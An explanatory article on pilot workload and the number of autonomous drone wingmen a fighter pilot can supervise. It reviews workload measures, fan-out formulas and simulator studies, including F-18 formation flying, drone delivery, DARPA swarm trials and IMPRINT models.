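# How many autonomous wingmen can a fighter pilot supervise? Workload, task saturation and cockpit design

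## The pilot's task and how workload is measured

Several air forces plan to fly crewed fighters alongside autonomous wingmen, or drones, which are uncrewed jets that fly themselves and carry out orders from the fighter's pilot. The pilot supervises a drone by giving it orders, watching its progress and stepping in when something goes wrong, without steering it continuously. The number of drones one pilot can supervise while also flying, and perhaps fighting in, another jet depends on the limits of human attention as well as on the aircraft. Researchers have studied this with simulators, computer models and, more recently, flight tests.

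The US military calls its autonomous wingmen Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA. They are large and jet-powered, and the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists air-to-air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance among their possible missions. Air Force officials have estimated that one might cost roughly a third as much as a crewed fighter. The first two prototypes, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, flew in August and October 2025. *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development* (Seck, 2026) reports that the Air Force chose both for production on 16 June 2026, as the FQ-42 and FQ-44. Each type needs flight autonomy software to keep the aircraft flying safely and mission autonomy software to decide how it carries out an order. Defense Daily's *General Atomics And Anduril Continue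 Into CCA EMD* reported that the Air Force picked Shield AI, Collins Aerospace and Anduril to work on mission autonomy for the development phase. An early plan for 1,000 CCAs assumed two per crewed fighter, but a pilot may be able to supervise more or fewer.

In a hypothetical but ordinary few minutes of a mission, a pilot is flying towards a patrol area with two drones ahead. The radar picks up two unknown aircraft, and the pilot orders one drone to move closer and identify them. A controller radios the position of a third. While the pilot is answering, the first drone sends a request to attack, and a tone in the headset warns that a hostile radar has locked on to the pilot's own jet. The second drone, which the pilot last checked a minute ago, is still circling a point that no longer matters. The pilot has to turn away from the threat before dealing with anything else.

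In *Human Performance Modeling*, a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Andrews (2020) divided the pilot's job into four simultaneous tasks: flying the aircraft, directing the drones, fighting with the pilot's own weapons and listening to the radio. Directing the drones adds to the pilot's workload unless another person or an automated system takes over one of the other three tasks.

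### Workload, saturation and awareness

Workload is the share of a pilot's limited attention and effort that the current tasks demand. It depends on the pilot as well as the tasks, so the same job can demand more of a novice, who has to think through steps that an experienced pilot does by habit.

Task saturation sets in when tasks arrive faster than the pilot can handle them, so that the pilot delays some, does some badly or drops them. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022) gives military accident investigators a code for it, which applies when the information a person was processing exceeded that person's mental resources in the time available. The guide has a separate code for fixation, in which someone attends to a few cues and shuts out the rest, but investigators are to record fixation as task saturation where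 saturation was the cause. A saturated pilot may therefore look calm while concentrating on one display and not reading the others.

Situation awareness is knowing where one's own, friendly and enemy aircraft are, what they are doing and what they will do next. The pilot in the invented mission has lost some of it because he or she does not know that the second drone needs a new order. High workload can cause such a loss because the tasks compete for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) pointed out in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that low workload can also cause it, through boredom and complacency. Giving the drones more of the work does not automatically restore the pilot's situation awareness.

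Peak workload matters more than average workload, partly because of how people respond to rising demand. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Cognitive Limits on Simultaneous Control of Multiple Unmanned Spacecraft* (2010), a review that drew its evidence from air traffic control and drone operation, describes a wide range of demand over which people keep their performance steady by working harder. Beyond that range performance declines, and in overload it falls below an acceptable level. A pilot also cannot save attention for later. Spare capacity in minute three does not help with a missile warning in minute seven, and a flight with a comfortable average workload can still include a half-minute with more work than the pilot can do in that time. In Andrews's model of a pilot with drones, the workload score stayed in the low 40s for long stretches but reached 61 when an attack coincided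 with a radio message, just above the model's saturation threshold of 60.

Workload also depends on which tasks coincide. According to psychologist Christopher Wickens's multiple resource theory, people have several separate pools of mental capacity, divided by sense and by kind of thinking, among other things, and tasks interfere with each other when they draw on the same pool. Most people can scan a crowd while listening to music, but they struggle to follow two conversations at once. In a cockpit, reading a text message from a drone takes the pilot's eyes off the radar display. Replacing the text with a synthetic voice frees the eyes, but the pilot may then have to listen to the drone and the radio at the same time.

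Even if information were spread perfectly across the senses, one bottleneck would remain. Cummings and Mitchell argue that people can solve only one complex problem at a time. People can switch quickly between problems, but those that need real thought form a queue, whether they were seen or heard.

### Ratings, spare tasks, body signals and computed scores

Nobody can observe workload directly. Researchers infer it, and each of their methods has a blind spot that matters for pilots.

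The most common standard tool is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate it on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. Each scale runs to 100 in steps of five. For each of the fifteen possible pairs of scales, the raters also choose the one closer to their own idea of workload. The number of times they choose a scale is its weight, and the score is the weighted average of the six ratings. Hart and Staveland, in *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, based the index on ratings from 16 experiments, ranging from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. According to NASA's manual, the scores vary much less between raters than a single overall rating does.

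A single NASA-TLX form cannot show when workload peaked during a flight. A pilot who was saturated for twenty seconds of a ten-minute flight fills in one form for the whole ten minutes, so the score can be modest despite a short and dangerous peak. Memory also distorts the answers, and Andrews warns that people may accurately recall only the hardest or the most recent part of a task.

A second method is to give people an extra task and see how much capacity they have left for it. The Defense Intelligence Agency gives the example of a driver who must press a button whenever a light flashes. If the driver is told to put driving first, slow or missed presses indicate that driving is using up their attention. This method reveals strain that performance on the main task conceals, since a person on the flat stretch of the curve performs well but may be close to overload. However, the extra task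 has to draw on the mental resource being measured. Flashing lights test spare visual attention, so they would reveal little about a pilot who is struggling to follow three voices on the radio. The extra task also adds to the workload it measures, which is tolerable in a simulator but hard to justify in a real fighter.

Physiological signals can be recorded continuously without giving the pilot an extra task, so they can in principle catch a peak in workload as it happens. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity, and researchers usually look for signs of workload in the rhythms between 4 and 13 cycles per second. Heart rate and its variability are other possible measures. The Defense Intelligence Agency says such measures have had some success in recognising states close to overload, but notes that physiology alone does not directly measure how well the person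 is doing the task. The approach also assumes that more work produces more anxiety, which then shows up in the body. This assumption is a problem in combat, where being under fire can raise a pilot's heart rate regardless of the number of drones.

Eye-trackers record where a person looks. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, cite experiments in which gaze patterns differed significantly between behavioural states, but they add that the equipment is hard to use in many of the places where robots work. A more basic problem, they argue, is that most of the effort of directing a robot is thinking, and they had no instrument that could detect whether a user was concentrating on the robot or daydreaming. A pilot can likewise look at a drone's symbol without taking in what it means.

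The remaining method needs no pilot. IMPRINT, the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, is a US military simulation program that predicts workload from the estimated demands of each task. An analyst breaks the mission into tasks and specifies their order, who does each one and how long it takes, usually as a range. Each task then gets scores of up to seven for the demands it makes, under a scheme called VACP (visual, auditory, cognitive and psychomotor). The version that Andrews used has seven channels: sight, hearing, thought, fine movement, gross movement, speech and touch. The program simulates the mission, many times if the analyst wishes, and adds up the scores of all the tasks in progress at each instant. This produces a curve of workload over time, which the questionnaire cannot provide.

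Some made-up scores show how the sum works and where it can mislead. Suppose that flying level scores 4 for sight, 1 for thought and 3 for fine movement, and that reading a drone's status from a screen scores 5 for sight and 4 for thought. Together they make 17. If the pilot hears the status instead, the 5 for sight becomes a 5 for hearing and the total is still 17. But the demands on sight add up to 9 with the screen, more than any single task could score, and only 4 with speech. Multiple resource theory therefore predicts much less interference between the tasks when the status is spoken. An analyst can see this difference only by looking at the channels separately.

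The larger weakness is that every number in the curve depends on somebody's judgement. Subject experts supplied the rating scale, and the analyst decided which tasks to include and how to sequence them. IMPRINT is cheap and puts nobody at risk, so it is good for comparing many designs before anyone builds them. But a peak in its output is a prediction that needs to be tested with real pilots.

### Fan-out

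All these methods measure a person's workload, but they don't show how many drones that person can handle. To estimate that number, researchers have used fan-out, which is computed from how long each vehicle can be left alone and how long it needs attention.

Olsen and Goodrich worked the idea out for ground robots. Their illustration is a simple robot that takes a compass heading from its user, drives until it meets a tree or a rock, and stops. While it is driving, the user can do something else. The time until its performance drops below an acceptable level is its neglect time. The time the user then needs to get it going again is its interaction time. Over one full cycle the robot therefore takes up this share of the user's time:

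interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

If one robot takes a fifth of the user's time, five robots take all of it. Fan-out is the share turned upside down:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

In a hypothetical example, a pilot can leave a drone alone for 60 seconds before it needs 15 seconds of attention. Its fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. The pilot gives 15 seconds to each of five drones, and after 75 seconds the first one needs attention again.

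The pilot in the example is busy for all of those 75 seconds, which is a reason to doubt the figure of five drones. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance fell significantly once they were busy for more than 70 per cent of the time. Limiting the pilot to 70 per cent reduces the five drones to three and a half, and that does not count the time spent flying the fighter.

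The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting. One cause of waiting is the queue, when the operator is busy with another vehicle. Another is lost situation awareness, when the operator has not noticed that the vehicle needs anything. Both lengthen the time it takes to put the vehicle right, so they go below the line:

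fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the drone in the example has to wait another 15 seconds while the pilot flies, the pilot can supervise 60/30 + 1 = 3 drones instead of five, even though the drones themselves have not changed.

To see how much waiting costs in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had twelve people, nine of them with some piloting experience, each supervise four simulated uncrewed aircraft on a mission against air defences. The aircraft followed planned routes by themselves. The operators had to replan when threats or targets changed and, in most versions, to arm and fire the weapons. There were four versions of the software, with three people on each:

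- a table of the schedule
- a graphical timeline
- a timeline that flagged busy periods ahead and suggested changes
- a timeline with a computer that armed and fired on its own unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds

Unnoticed problems caused far more waiting than queues, on average 264 seconds against 35. They accounted for 63 per cent of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72 per cent in the harder ones. When Cummings and Mitchell put the measured waits into the formula, the predicted capacity in the harder sessions fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the software. The smallest drop, 36 per cent, came with the most automated version, in which the computer did the arming and firing but operators still had to replan routes and judge whether each attack was appropriate.

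People using the version with suggestions became absorbed in fixing the busy periods that the computer predicted and overlooked aircraft that needed them at that moment. In the harder sessions, their queues were longer than those of people with the plain timeline. Cummings and Mitchell say that having only three people per version limits how far the results generalise. Still, a feature meant to help could plausibly be a hazard in a cockpit if it takes attention away from the present, because the pilot has less attention to spare than these operators had.

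Interaction time depends on more than the drone itself. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, catching up with its situation, planning what it should do, and translating the plan into commands. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows, and Olsen and Goodrich suspected that catching up sets the upper limit on fan-out, however capable the robots become. Better autonomy may not help if a more capable robot needs more elaborate orders. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood measured how many robots people could run, then worked backwards through the equation to calculate the interaction effort. Researchers can measure fan-out without the equation by adding robots until the results stop improving, though this takes a great many trials. The results may also stop improving for a reason unrelated to the user, such as having only two targets for three robots.

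The formula is a weak guide for a fighter pilot, mainly because its operators had no aircraft of their own to fly. Counting the pilot's jet as one more vehicle would not fix this, because the jet's neglect time is close to zero under missile attack and the drones must wait until the pilot has escaped. The formula also assumes identical vehicles with independent tasks. Drones on a combat mission may carry different sensors and weapons, and Olsen and Goodrich expected users to need extra mental adjustment whenever they switch between unlike robots. The drones' tasks are not independent either, since one group of enemy fighters can make all of them need the pilot within the same few seconds, even if their neglect time averages 60 seconds.

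Neglect time shrinks when the mission gets harder. Olsen and Goodrich's robot stopped more often where the trees stood closer together, and users who distrusted a robot interrupted it sooner. A neglect time measured on a quiet transit flight would be a poor guide to the same drone in defended airspace. Waiting can also do more harm there, because a drone within range of a missile battery may be lost, whereas a robot stopped at a tree loses only time.

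Cummings and Mitchell warn that even their corrected formula gives an upper limit rather than an exact prediction. In the simulations they reviewed, operators controlled from one to twelve uncrewed aircraft, depending on how autonomous the aircraft were. The Defense Intelligence Agency, drawing on studies of air traffic controllers and remote operators, put the limit at 16 craft when the operator only picks destinations, seven for moderately complex piloting or mission tasks, and four when the craft are complex and of different kinds.

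## Flying and awareness when drones are added

Fan-out does not account for the pilot's own flying. Researchers can test how drones affect this flying by giving the pilot a precise flying task, adding drones and measuring how much worse the pilot performs. McMullen and Grass (2013), in *Effects of UAV Supervisory Control on F-18 Formation Flight Performance*, did this with 34 military fighter aviators at a naval air station in California.

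### Formation flying with six drones

The aviators used the US Navy's F-18 training simulators, which have a realistic cockpit and outside view but do not move. Each pilot had to hold "parade position", about 80 feet from a computer-controlled lead aircraft, for five minutes while the leader made three turns to intercept a pair of enemy fighters. Pilots would not normally fly so close in combat, but McMullen and Grass chose the position because holding it takes constant effort, so the distance between the two aircraft soon changes when the pilot is distracted.

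After a warm-up, every pilot flew one session without a second task and then, in random order, two sessions with different second tasks. In one of these tasks, which was familiar, the pilot copied a tank's coordinates from the radio, typed them into the mission computer, read them back and looked for the tank with an infrared targeting pod.

For the other task, the pilot supervised six drones from a tablet fixed to the left canopy rail. Two drones carried cameras and four carried one weapon each. The pilot sent the camera drones to four sites by dragging lines across a map, then opened the pictures, zoomed in and marked each site as safe or a threat. The last site always held two missile launchers. The simulation always shot down the first two armed drones, so the pilot had to send the other two and then check a new picture to see whether both launchers were gone.

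| Session | Mean following distance | Mean variation within a session (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| No second task | 166 ft | 75 ft |
| Targeting pod | 238 ft | 100 ft |
| Six drones | 281 ft | 129 ft |

McMullen and Grass used paired t-tests to compare each pilot's sessions, and all the differences were significant at the 5 per cent level. For distance, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the tasks had equal effects) was 0.015 between the pod and the drones, and below 0.0001 between either task and plain flying. For variation, it was 0.046 between the pod and the drones, 0.022 between the pod and plain flying, and 0.007 between the drones and plain flying. On average, supervising drones was harder than the pod task.

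The averages don't show how much the pilots differed. In the thesis's table of individual results, the median distance was 226 feet with the pod and 227 feet with the drones. Twenty pilots flew farther back with the drones than with the pod, twelve flew closer and one did the same. Much of the gap between the averages came from three pilots who trailed the leader by more than 650 feet while supervising drones. Supervising drones affected most pilots' flying about as much as a routine sensor task did, but it affected a few far more. An air force setting a ratio for all its pilots would have to account for those few.

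These figures cover 33 of the 34 pilots. McMullen and Grass excluded the other for failing to keep close formation as instructed. He averaged 300 feet with no second task and 1,064 feet with the pod, so he may simply have been saturated.

The distance measurements were also rough. The simulators could not export distances, so the researchers replayed each flight and wrote down a reading every six seconds. On the simulator model that 25 of the 33 pilots used, the readings jumped around, and the researchers filtered out the jumps with a cut-off chosen for each session. The difference in distance between the pod task and the drone task was not significant among those 25 pilots (p = 0.10), but it was significant among the eight who used the other model (p = 0.04). The finding that pilots flew farther back with either task than with none is firmer, because it was significant in both groups.

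Some of the extra disruption from the drones may have been due to novelty. The pilots were well trained on the pod but had learned to use the tablet that day. Even so, they rated the workload of the two tasks almost identically afterwards, and 76 per cent cleared the missile threat.

McMullen and Grass detected no protective effect of experience. The pilots had between 400 and 3,200 flight hours, and those with more hours flew only slightly closer to the leader, by about 35 feet in the drone sessions. The researchers could not fit a satisfactory statistical model, so they could have missed a modest benefit. They also recruited only pilots with mid-level qualifications, so we can't infer how a newly trained wingman or a senior strike leader would cope.

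The experiment is from 2013, and its drones could do little by themselves. They flew to the point the pilot chose, circled there and took pictures or released a weapon. They could not recognise a launcher in their pictures, suggest an attack or replace a lost drone. Better mission autonomy could relieve the pilot of much of that work. But the scenario was undemanding, with one fixed target and no missile aimed at the pilot's own jet. Because the number of drones was always six, the experiment could measure the effect of one particular job on the pilot, but not how many drones a pilot can supervise.

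### Finding a drone on the map

A pilot can hold formation and still lose track of the drones. Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, tested this by asking pilots to look at a particular drone and timing how long their eyes took to reach it. They reasoned that a pilot who knows where the drone is will look straight at it, while one who doesn't will have to search.

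Five professional military helicopter pilots, averaging 2,265 flight hours, commanded drones from an attack helicopter simulator at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, without having to fly the helicopter. They read instructions on a side screen for what each drone should do, such as fly to a point or attack a target, and gave the orders by touching a large central map. They began with one drone and worked up to seven over 44 tasks. Occasionally the instructions were to look at one of the drones, and the researchers used eye tracking to measure how long the pilots' gaze took to move from the text to the drone.

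| Drones | Responses timed | Median time | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 0.48 s | 0.74 s | 0.66 s |
| 3 | 7 | 0.80 s | 0.83 s | 0.23 s |
| 4 | 6 | 0.54 s | 0.68 s | 0.40 s |
| 6 | 16 | 0.75 s | 1.00 s | 0.75 s |
| 7 | 14 | 0.67 s | 0.96 s | 0.71 s |

Shillig and colleagues had expected people to keep track of five to seven objects. They concluded that the real capacity was much lower, because responses slowed between two drones and three. They also concluded that awareness declined further as more drones were added, because response times became more variable. The data are too weak to support these conclusions. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.17. The median response time with four drones was close to the median with two. The spread with seven was hardly wider than with two, although the researchers attributed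 the slowest two-drone responses to insufficient training. Because the number of drones only ever increased, the pilots also gained practice as the task got harder.

The recordings of where the pilots looked are more useful than the times. When pilots knew where the drone was, they looked at the right part of the map within about a tenth of a second. A common failure was to confuse two objects. Pilots looked first at the wrong one, often the one they had dealt with most recently, and then immediately at the right one. When their awareness was worse, they first looked nowhere near the drone and had to search for it. In one example, the pilot looked near three other map points before finding the drone, and the whole search took half a second.

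Losing half a second matters little if the pilot is only looking. Mixing up two drones could matter much more if the pilot gives an order before noticing the mistake, especially an order to attack. The experiment's text also told the pilot which drone to look for, a prompt that a cockpit may lack. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, most of the waiting occurred because operators had not noticed that an aircraft needed them. A pilot might be able to find any of seven drones in under a second when asked, yet still leave one circling uselessly for minutes.

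### A hundred drones and no aircraft to fly

People who supervise drones as their only job have been tested with many more of them. In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied six pilots at Wing, a drone delivery company, as they ran simulated deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth. Each pilot worked two one-hour sessions at a desk with two monitors. They had about 30 drones in the air at once in the first session, and an average of 76 and up to 96 in the second. During each session, one crewed aircraft came near the drones' area, then two did, and finally the weather turned bad.

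The researchers estimated workload from wearable sensors that recorded signals including heart rate, eye movements, speech and muscle activity. On a scale where 60 marks overload, the estimate averaged about 29 in both sessions and never came close to the threshold. The pilots rated their own workload even lower. An IMPRINT model built for the study had predicted averages of 78 with the smaller number of drones and 92 with the larger, which would have meant constant overload. The researchers blamed the gap on the tool's limits and the lack of good workload models for this kind of job.

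The pilots could manage so many drones because they made very few decisions about them. Wing's software assigned the orders and flew the deliveries. A pilot could pause the system to stop further departures, or order drones to land, but the experiment left out the landing order. The pilots spent most of their time watching for other people's aircraft, so tripling the number of drones would add little to their work. About half of their glances went to the display of crewed air traffic and only a fifth to the display of Wing's drones.

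Even when their workload was low, the participants did not notice everything. In the sessions with fewer drones, four of the six had not paused operations two minutes after the bad weather report appeared, and three still had not after more than five minutes. They did better in the second session, when they had already seen the weather change once.

Field trials by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) are closer to combat. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. At the final exercise, in November 2021, one person at a time commanded a swarm of small flying and wheeled robots that searched a mock town for hostile people, explosives and high-value targets. Printed tags and radio beacons stood in for all of these. On the main test days, each swarm had more than 80 real robots and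 at least 30 simulated ones.

The commander wore a virtual reality headset and mostly launched parts of a plan the team had prepared before the mission. For anything else, the commander could pick a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the software choose which robots to send. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Julie Adams, who led the research, compares this to a quarterback choosing a play and making small adjustments.

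The commanders completed their missions but often crossed the overload threshold. Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, made at five-second intervals, 3.2 per cent were in overload, which is about half an hour out of 17 hours. According to Oregon State University, the overloads lasted "just for a few minutes at a time".

The true figure could be higher or lower, because Adams and colleagues could not measure the commanders' visual workload. Their eye-tracker did not fit under the headset, so they used a constant average from an older model, which cannot show when a commander had too much to look at. The study also had only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years.

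### Why these numbers do not transfer

The Wing pilots and swarm commanders were not flying, so they could give the drones all their attention and look away from the window without endangering themselves. The F-18 pilots also had an aircraft to control, and their flying suffered with only six drones.

Supervising a hundred drones can be less work than supervising three if the hundred share one decision and the three each need their own. A Wing pilot mainly decided whether to keep operating, and a swarm commander could send a group of robots to a building without caring which ones went. A fighter pilot with two or four drones may have to choose between particular aircraft with different weapons and fuel, and judge whether each attack is appropriate.

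Mistakes also had minor consequences. The DARPA robots cost about $750 to $3,900 each, and a "neutralized" one could return to the mission after visiting a simulated medic. Losing a CCA would be far more expensive and would also deprive the pilot of whatever protection it was giving.

The number of drones would also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload. When a clip had two fewer drones than the one before, people tended to rate it at least as demanding as when the number had not changed. This effect disappeared with larger changes, and accuracy fell when the number jumped by eight or more. The effects were small, and the participants only watched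 the drones. If the effects carry over to a cockpit, though, a pilot who has just lost one of four drones will not immediately find the work easier.

The timing of overload may matter most. A swarm commander in a building could be overloaded for a few minutes while the robots carried on with their tasks, and the mission could still succeed. A fighter pilot, however, is likely to be overloaded when enemy aircraft are close.

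## Three drones against four enemy aircraft: a simulator study and its workload model

In the Autonomy for Air Combat Missions study, sponsored by the Office of the US Secretary of Defense, pilots had to direct drones and fight enemy aircraft at the same time. Other researchers later used video of the pilots to build a model of their workload. *Reshaping Airpower* (Andrews, Rusnock and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment and the model. Andrews's thesis on pilot workload also uses the model to compare ways of commanding the drones.

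### The simulated fight

Nine experienced former military pilots took part. After training and practice, each flew four trials in a virtual cockpit, with a fighter and three drones against four enemy aircraft. They had ten minutes to destroy the enemy aircraft. A friendly bomber would then arrive, and any still flying could attack it. A trial ended early if the pilot's side destroyed all the enemy aircraft, or if the enemy shot down the pilot or all three drones.

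The drones could carry out an attack by themselves using the Tactical Battle Manager, software developed by the US Naval Research Laboratory. Parry (2017), in *NRL's UAV 'Wingman' Technology Used in Air Combat Trials*, reports that a drone running this software could choose a new objective when the fight took an unexpected turn, even if the pilot was out of contact. In the first tests with people, expert pilots were positive about trusting the software with a drone under their command. This suggests they were willing to delegate, but does not show how much work delegation saved them.

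Pilots gave their orders by voice. They pressed a switch on the stick, spoke the order and pressed again to confirm it. They could choose between three delegation levels, which differ in how much of a task the pilot hands over. Andrews counted the orders in the video:

| Delegation level | Example | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering order | "Turn left 45 degrees" | 186 | 34.8% |
| Directed engagement | "Intercept target 1" | 100 | 18.7% |
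| Whole attack | "Attack target 1" | 249 | 46.5% |

For a directed engagement, the pilot decides where the drones should go and the drones work out how to get there in formation. For a whole attack, the drones also decide how to attack and do not need the pilot to approve their plan, but the pilot can still stop them.

If the counts cover all 36 trials, the pilots gave about 15 orders per trial, or one every 35 seconds. They had to repeat about one order in eight. Although they could delegate a whole attack in a few words, they used more than a third of their orders to steer the drones. They may have been positioning the drones for a later attack or disagreeing with the software's choices. Pilots overrode a drone in 15 of the 22 cases where Andrews recorded a decision about whether to do so, which is some evidence of disagreement.

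Every trial had three drones, so the study alone can't show how much workload the drones added. The pilots filled in NASA-TLX questionnaires, but there were no ratings from flights with fewer or no drones to compare them with. The model made that comparison possible without bringing the pilots back.

### Building a model from the video

Andrews and colleagues built the model in IMPRINT, with a loop of tasks for each of the four parts of the pilot's job. All four loops run at once, and these examples, with scores from the thesis, show how much each can add to the total score:

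| Loop | Example of a task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft | Scan the surroundings | 11.2 |
| Directing the drones | Order a whole attack | 10.9 |
| Fighting with the pilot's own aircraft | Fly to a target | 22.6 |
| Listening to the radio | Receive a message | 9.6 |

People who had worked on the study's cockpit supplied the demand scores. Most of the task times and the probability of each outcome came from the video. For example, the simulated pilot has a 12 per cent chance of having to repeat an order. The researchers ran the model 1,000 times to see how the fights ended and used 30 runs to calculate average workload.

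IMPRINT can calculate workload with a simple or an advanced method, and the researchers used the simple one. *Mental Workload and ARL Workload Modeling Tools* (Mitchell, 2000) explains that with this method, high workload does not affect how the simulated person performs. The video-based times and probabilities already include the real pilots' delays and mistakes, but workload peaks in the simulation do not cause additional ones. The model can therefore predict when a pilot might become saturated, but not which tasks the pilot would then drop or whether dropping them would lose the fight.

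Andrews checked the model against the real trials and found an average error of about 1 per cent for drone survival and 6 per cent for enemy aircraft survival. The model's survival probabilities came from those same trials, so the close match is weaker support than it seems. Predicting the results of trials that the researchers had not used to build the model would have been a better test.

The model's fights also lasted longer, averaging 9.42 minutes against 8.58 in the study. Andrews accepted the match because the 99 per cent confidence intervals overlapped, but the study's interval only just includes the model's average. The more usual 95 per cent interval would be narrower, at roughly 7.9 to 9.2 minutes, and would exclude it.

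Andrews suspected that the simulated fights ran long because the model could not represent several attacks in quick succession. That would be a serious gap for this purpose, since such attacks might saturate a pilot. The workload scores had no comparable check, because Andrews had pilots' NASA-TLX ratings from only one set-up and could not test whether the model's scores rose and fell with them.

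### Radio calls during an attack

The simulated pilot's average workload was 42.34 with three drones and 33.83 without them, so the drones raised it by about a quarter. On average, 1.58 of the four enemy aircraft survived when the pilot had drones, compared with 3.78 when the pilot fought alone.

The drones made the pilot's side far more effective, but it still usually failed to complete the mission. It destroyed all four enemy aircraft in only 18.4 per cent of the simulated fights. In the others, at least one was left to threaten the bomber.

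The size of the improvement depends largely on two probabilities from the video. A drone that fought an enemy aircraft destroyed it 55 per cent of the time, while a pilot did so 11 per cent of the time. However, pilots in the study could send three drones ahead, and the model assumes that they all held back behind them. A pilot fighting alone would probably use different tactics, so 3.78 is a poor guide to what a pilot without drones would achieve.

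Average workload was well below the saturation threshold of 60. In the simulated fight that Andrews and colleagues plotted, though, workload passed 60 twice, both times when a radio message arrived. At the peak of 61, the pilot was doing one task from each loop, and the scores in the thesis add up almost exactly to that figure:

| Task at the peak | Score |
|---|---|
| Scan the surroundings | 11.2 |
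| Check whether a target has been destroyed | 17.2 |
| Fly to a target | 22.6 |
| Receive a radio message | 9.6 |
| Total | 60.6 |

The radio message had the lowest score of the four tasks, but it pushed the total past 60 because the other three already added up to 51. A pilot can put off checking on a drone for a few seconds, but somebody else decides when to call on the radio. Without drones, the total peaked at 47, when a radio message arrived while the pilot was attacking.

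Andrews and colleagues conclude that the workload would generally be manageable if the pilot could hand off some of the communication. They warn that real missions are likely to involve more radio traffic than the simulation did. Their model also left out the physical strain of hard manoeuvres and some of the scanning that pilots do to maintain situation awareness. Including these would probably have raised the workload scores.

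The scoring may also overstate workload, because it counts thought twice for some tasks. Flying to a target involves a display and a stick, and the model has a separate set of scores for each. Both sets include 6.8 points for thought, so the task adds 13.6 points for thought alone. Checking a target also counts thought twice, once for the display and once for the headset. If each task counted thought only once, the peak would be 49.2 instead of 60.6. Counting some extra thought for using two devices may be reasonable, but whether the pilot crosses the threshold depends on this choice.

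Spoken orders use the same hearing and speech as a radio call, so they could make the radio problem worse than the total score reflects. A pilot might miss the call or have to repeat the order even when the total is well below 60.

### Where the threshold of 60 comes from

The threshold came from models of other jobs. One of these jobs was flying the MQ-1B Predator, a surveillance drone that a pilot controls from a ground station. The US Air Force was short of Predator pilots and wanted to know whether one pilot could fly several drones at once. In *Architecture Based Workload Analysis of UAS Multi-Aircraft Control*, McGrogan and Schneider (2011) built an IMPRINT model of the job and asked serving Predator pilots whether it was realistic.

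The pilots said that the hardest surveillance work, following events on the ground as they developed, took all their attention even with a single aircraft. They had to fly the aircraft by hand during this work, and they coped by passing some of the communication to other crew members. McGrogan and Schneider simulated twelve hours of this work and found that the workload score was below 58.3 for 90 per cent of the time. They rounded this up to 60 and used it as the threshold.

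A score of 60 therefore marks the most demanding tenth of a job that pilots found very hard but could do with help. Nobody measured a drop in performance at that score. McGrogan and Schneider said performance might suffer above 60 "over extended periods of time". By that standard, a brief peak of 61 would not show that a fighter pilot was saturated.

McGrogan and Schneider then increased the number of aircraft. They simulated shifts of routine surveillance, and similar shifts in which one aircraft had about half an hour of the harder work:

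| Predators per pilot | Time above 60, routine work only | Time above 60, with half an hour of harder work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 21.5% | 29.3% |

The time above the threshold rose steeply because the pilot's tasks overlapped more often. With two aircraft, the pilot still had long periods with nothing to do, so a task for one aircraft often fell in a gap between tasks for the other. With four, two or three aircraft often needed attention at once. These figures show how a workload that looks comfortable with two aircraft can become unmanageable with four, but they do not give a limit for fighter pilots, because they describe an old aircraft that needed a lot of attention and a pilot sitting safely on the ground.

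Communication also caused sharp peaks in workload in this model. In one example, the pilot was changing an aircraft's course, a task with a score of 12, when someone spoke to them. Listening and replying scored only 4 on its own, but the total rose to 23.3 because the model added a penalty of 7.3 for doing both tasks at once.

This penalty makes it hard to apply the same threshold to the fighter model. McGrogan and Schneider used a calculation that adds points when tasks interfere, whereas the simple option in IMPRINT, as Mitchell explains, only adds up the task scores. When three text messages reached a Predator pilot during the harder surveillance work, the scores added up to 33.6, and on the simple scale the pilot would have seemed to have plenty of capacity left. The interference penalties brought the total to 105.8.

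Some combinations of tasks that score below 60 in the fighter model could therefore score well above it on the Predator scale. Counting thought twice has the opposite effect, and the published scores don't show how far the two errors cancel out. A peak of 61 in the fighter model is therefore not evidence that a pilot has passed the threshold of 60 on the Predator scale.

McGrogan and Schneider noted that Army researchers had also used 60, in a model of a test vehicle's crew. *Human Performance Modeling and Decision Analysis in a Concept Crew Workstation* describes the job in that vehicle as controlling several experimental ground robots while doing ordinary command tasks. That job resembles supervising drones more than flying a single Predator does, but it is still far from air combat.

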